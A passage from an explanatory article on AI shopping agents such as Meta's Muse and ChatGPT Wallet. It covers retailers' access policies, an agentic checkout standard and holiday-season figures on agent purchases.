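Shopify supplies the software behind millions of independent online shops, so its decisions affect many small sellers. Two days after Amazon blocked Muse, Albu (2026) reported in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* that Muse would be able to pay across those shops through Shop Pay, Shopify's checkout service. On 28 September Shopify also opened its checkout to agents that work inside a shopper's browser. They can change the delivery address, apply a discount code and, once the shopper agrees, place the order. McSaveney (2026) points out in *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* that shops got this automatically and that Shopify's documentation describes no way to turn it off.

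Walmart prefers to put its own assistant, Sparky, inside other companies' apps. In ChatGPT, a customer links a Walmart account, the two shopping carts sync, and the customer pays in Walmart's system. *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026) reports that Walmart also decides which products Muse can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how it ranks them.

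Target's customers can open the store in ChatGPT, describe an occasion and buy several of the suggested products in one checkout, according to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). Etsy was the first marketplace to sell through ChatGPT, in September 2025. Etsy does not appear to have announced a policy on Muse.

eBay's user agreement forbids "buy-for-me agents" that place orders without human review. Muse asks its user before buying, so it may not break that rule. But eBay has also started to keep Muse from browsing, according to Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse*. One person had used Muse for weeks to compile a daily digest of watches for sale, until it could no longer open the listings. On 12 November access was still inconsistent, and Muse sometimes sent people to other websites that mirrored eBay's listings.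 Those shoppers then had to judge whether the other site was trustworthy, which they wouldn't have needed to do on eBay.

### How an agreed standard works

In September 2025, OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard that shops can support to serve customers who shop through ChatGPT. Google announced a similar standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, in January 2026.

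1. The shop has already sent OpenAI a file of its products, with prices and stock. ChatGPT finds a $40 kettle in it.
2. ChatGPT asks the shop's server to open a checkout. The request carries a key agreed with the shop and a digital signature, so the shop knows which company is asking.
3. The server replies with the current price, tax and delivery options. With $3.20 in tax and $5 for delivery, the total is $48.20. If the kettle has sold out since the shop sent the file, ChatGPT learns that now.
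4. The customer approves the total. A payment company then issues a token, a substitute for the card number that works only at this shop, for a short time and for no more than $48.20.
5. ChatGPT passes the token to the shop, which can still refuse the order. If the shop accepts, it charges the token through its usual payment company and sends the kettle.

The shop remains the seller, so it handles returns and complaints. Customers never give ChatGPT a password for the shop, because they can order without an account there. Customers who want an agent to use their loyalty points have to link an account. Google's standard lets them do this by signing in on the shop's own page and giving the agent limited permission, which they can withdraw later.

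If Amazon and Meta agreed to use such a standard, it would deal with some of Amazon's complaints about Muse.

| Amazon's complaint | Effect of the standard |
|---|---|
| Muse hides that it is an agent | Solved, because each request identifies the company behind the agent |
| Meta gave no notice | Solved, because the shop has to connect first |
| Muse stores login details | Solved for ordinary orders, which need no shop password |
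| Muse collects data from accounts | Partly solved. Amazon would choose what to send, but Meta would still learn what the customer wanted and bought |
| Muse bypasses Amazon's personalised pages | Not solved, because Meta would still control what the customer sees |

The two companies would also still have to negotiate over advertising. A standard works only for shops that choose to connect, so Amazon could accept every technical detail and still refuse Muse.

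### OpenAI's Instant Checkout

OpenAI first used its standard for Instant Checkout, which let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. Walmart offered about 200,000 products there from November 2025. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that Walmart's conversion rate there, the share of visits that end in a purchase, was roughly a third of the rate for people who clicked through to its website. The comparison may make Instant Checkout look worse than it was, since people who click through are probably keener to buy. Walmart still found the experience unsatisfying and stopped using Instant Checkout.

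OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026, according to *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* by the research firm Forrester. Forrester noted that the service lacked information on what was in stock. The standard has a place for that information, so the service was more at fault than the standard.

OpenAI then focused on helping people find products. By March it had redesigned how ChatGPT compares products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). In September it let Shopify's merchants advertise in ChatGPT in the United States, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Shopify becomes OpenAI's first e-commerce partner with ChatGPT Ads integration*.

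On 13 November OpenAI returned to payments with ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The wallet works with "dots", OpenAI's personal agents, which compete with Muse. Before each purchase the customer reviews the items and the total, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a substitute card number, which the agent uses at the shop's existing checkout. OpenAI is limiting the first release to US subscribers on the Pro plan (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026).

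A shop therefore doesn't have to build a new checkout, but it may have to adjust its fraud filters. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that these filters may reject genuine orders because an agent looks like the bots they were built to stop. OpenAI asks shops to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for identifying agents by their signed requests. The wallet doesn't override a shop's deliberate ban on agents, and a shop could use the same signature to block them.

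### What Amazon's deal with OpenAI covers

On 27 February 2026, Amazon and OpenAI announced a partnership that includes a $50 billion investment by Amazon, cloud computing, and custom OpenAI models for Amazon's customer-facing products. A custom model could help Alexa for Shopping answer questions, but the announced terms do not appear to let ChatGPT read Amazon's listings or buy from its store.

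Forrester speculated that Instant Checkout might return as an Amazon "buy" button inside ChatGPT, or that the two companies might pool data on what people shop for. Neither company appears to have announced anything like this since, and there is no sign that Amazon has lifted its earlier bans on OpenAI's crawlers.

Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, whose Claude models help run its shopping assistant. In both partnerships, the AI company supplies technology that Amazon can use in its own store. Letting Muse in would be a bigger concession, because customers would then reach Amazon through Meta.

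Amazon has moved towards connecting its own agent to other shops by agreement. In March 2026 it began accepting product feeds from merchants who want to appear in Shop Direct, its display of goods from other shops. A merchant who sends a feed has chosen to take part, unlike the shops that complained about Buy For Me.

### Advice, clicks and purchases

Figures on AI shopping often mix three activities. A shopper can ask an AI which headphones to get and then buy them anywhere, including in a physical shop. They can click a link in the answer and pay on the shop's website themselves. Or they can have an agent place the order.

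Advice is by far the most common use of AI in shopping. In a National Retail Federation survey, 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their Thanksgiving weekend shopping (Bisaha, 2026, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*). Wahba cites figures showing that 54% of adults had already used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle a transaction for them. Fewer people than that will have let an agent buy something, because the 23% measures only trust.

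That caution seems reasonable. In a test by Visa, 22 personal AI agents each made 15 shopping trips for a TV, a laptop or a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase or suggestion that suited the shopper. The rest often failed because the agent had misunderstood the request or hadn't asked an obvious question.

Visits to US retail sites from AI services are growing quickly from a low level. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) found that they rose 91% in a year. Adobe also reports a 1,373% rise over two years, which implies that growth was much faster in the first year, when visits increased almost eightfold. Salesforce put the recent growth in US AI traffic at 67%, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). The two companies track different shops, so both figures could be right.

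Growth rates don't show how large the traffic is. Wahba cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain, which found in November that AI assistants accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. Those visits are worth more than average, though. On Cyber Monday they were 72% more likely than other visits to end in a purchase, and brought in 103% more revenue each. If AI services supplied 1 visit in every 100, their share of revenue would be:

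(1 × 2.03) / (1 × 2.03 + 99) ≈ 2%

The real share is probably lower, since Bain's figure was below 1%. The higher revenue may only reflect which shoppers use AI, as with Amazon's figure for spending per order. The same may be true of a survey in PYMNTS's *Black Friday's Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026), in which the heaviest users of AI expected to spend 46% more than average.

Purchases by agents are still tiny. Stripe's $20 million comes to about $1 for every $2,000 it processed over the same days in 2025. That figure excludes payments handled by other companies, and Stripe may not recognise every agent that types an ordinary card number into a checkout page. Adobe put US online spending from Black Friday to Cyber Monday at $41.5 billion. Agents' purchases would be less than 0.5% of that even if they were ten times what Stripe recorded.

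Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) gives a far more impressive-sounding figure. Forter, which checks online orders for fraud, counted 197 times as many agent orders over the long Thanksgiving weekend as in the 2025 peak season. The two companies' figures can both be right because agents bought almost nothing in 2025, before Muse existed. Forter reports multiples and shares, not the number of orders, and it has a commercial interest in shops accepting agents.

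Forter's data is more useful for showing how agents buy. In the week before Cyber Monday, Muse placed 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network, xAI's Grok 19% and ChatGPT 18%. Muse and Grok click through a shop's ordinary pages. ChatGPT's main service used OpenAI's standard, so the standard remained in use after Instant Checkout ended.

In early September, 85% of agent orders on the network went through an agreed standard. By late November only 20% did. Total agent orders had grown about sixteenfold, so for every 100 in early September there were now 1,600:

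| | Early September | Late November |
|---|---|---|
| Through an agreed standard | 85 | 320 |
| Through the shop's ordinary pages | 15 | 1,280 |

Orders through the standards nearly quadrupled, but their share fell by more than half. The arrival of Muse probably explains much of that fall. A retailer that accepts agents only through a standard would now turn away most of them.

These figures reflect limited access as well as demand, because Muse's users couldn't buy from Amazon, the largest US online shop, during the busiest shopping days of the year. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, described agent purchases as a "three-month-old technology" and said that people who tried it seemed to come back. Stripe profits if they do, but it is too early to say he is wrong.

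### The case for each policy

A ban makes most sense for a retailer that people already visit first. It keeps the retailer's adverts in front of shoppers, and the holiday figures suggest that it has led to few lost sales so far. eMarketer thought Amazon was right to stay closed while adoption was minimal, but would have to open up eventually. Max Sinclair, whose company helps brands appear in AI answers, said in TechRadar's *Amazon blocks ChatGPT's new shopping agent* that Amazon faces a paradox, because staying closed leaves the agents to its competitors, while opening up gives the agents the customer relationship.

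Independent sellers on Amazon and eBay have little say in whether agents can shop there. If the marketplace blocks Muse, a seller can't accept orders from it, even if they want to. Shoppers lose an easy way to compare prices, although a ban also protects them from badly made agents. An AI company benefits from a ban only if its users start buying from shops that allow its agent.

Open access suits AI companies best, because they don't need to negotiate with each shop. It can suit small sellers too. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) finds that agents respond less to adverts made for people, so a shop that doesn't sell advertising has less to lose by letting them in. Shopify earns most of its money from subscriptions and payments, so an order from an agent is worth about as much to it as any other. This difference in income probably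 explains much of the disagreement between Shopify and Amazon.

Small sellers may still want to be asked before Shopify shares their products with AI shopping services. *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel* (Manic, 2026) reports that a default setting shared eligible Shopify shops' products with Meta on launch day. The default saves work for owners who want the extra orders, but those who sell fragile or made-to-order goods might prefer customers to read the descriptions themselves.

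An agreed standard is the safer choice for a large retailer that wants orders from agents. The retailer keeps control of prices, stock and returns, and the AI company gets accurate data and fewer failed purchases. A small shop would struggle to build the connection alone and will usually depend on a supplier such as Shopify. The shopper gets a safer payment, but the agent may see only the products the shop chooses to send, while an agent that reads the ordinary website can look at everything a person could.

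Checkout inside an AI company's app is the most convenient option for someone who already knows what to buy. It also gives the AI company a reason to charge for each sale, and Landymore reports that Meta hopes transaction fees will help pay for Muse. Walmart's experience with Instant Checkout is a warning to other retailers, because convenience did not lead to more purchases. Putting Sparky inside ChatGPT still lets Walmart reach people there while running the checkout and keeping the customer's account.
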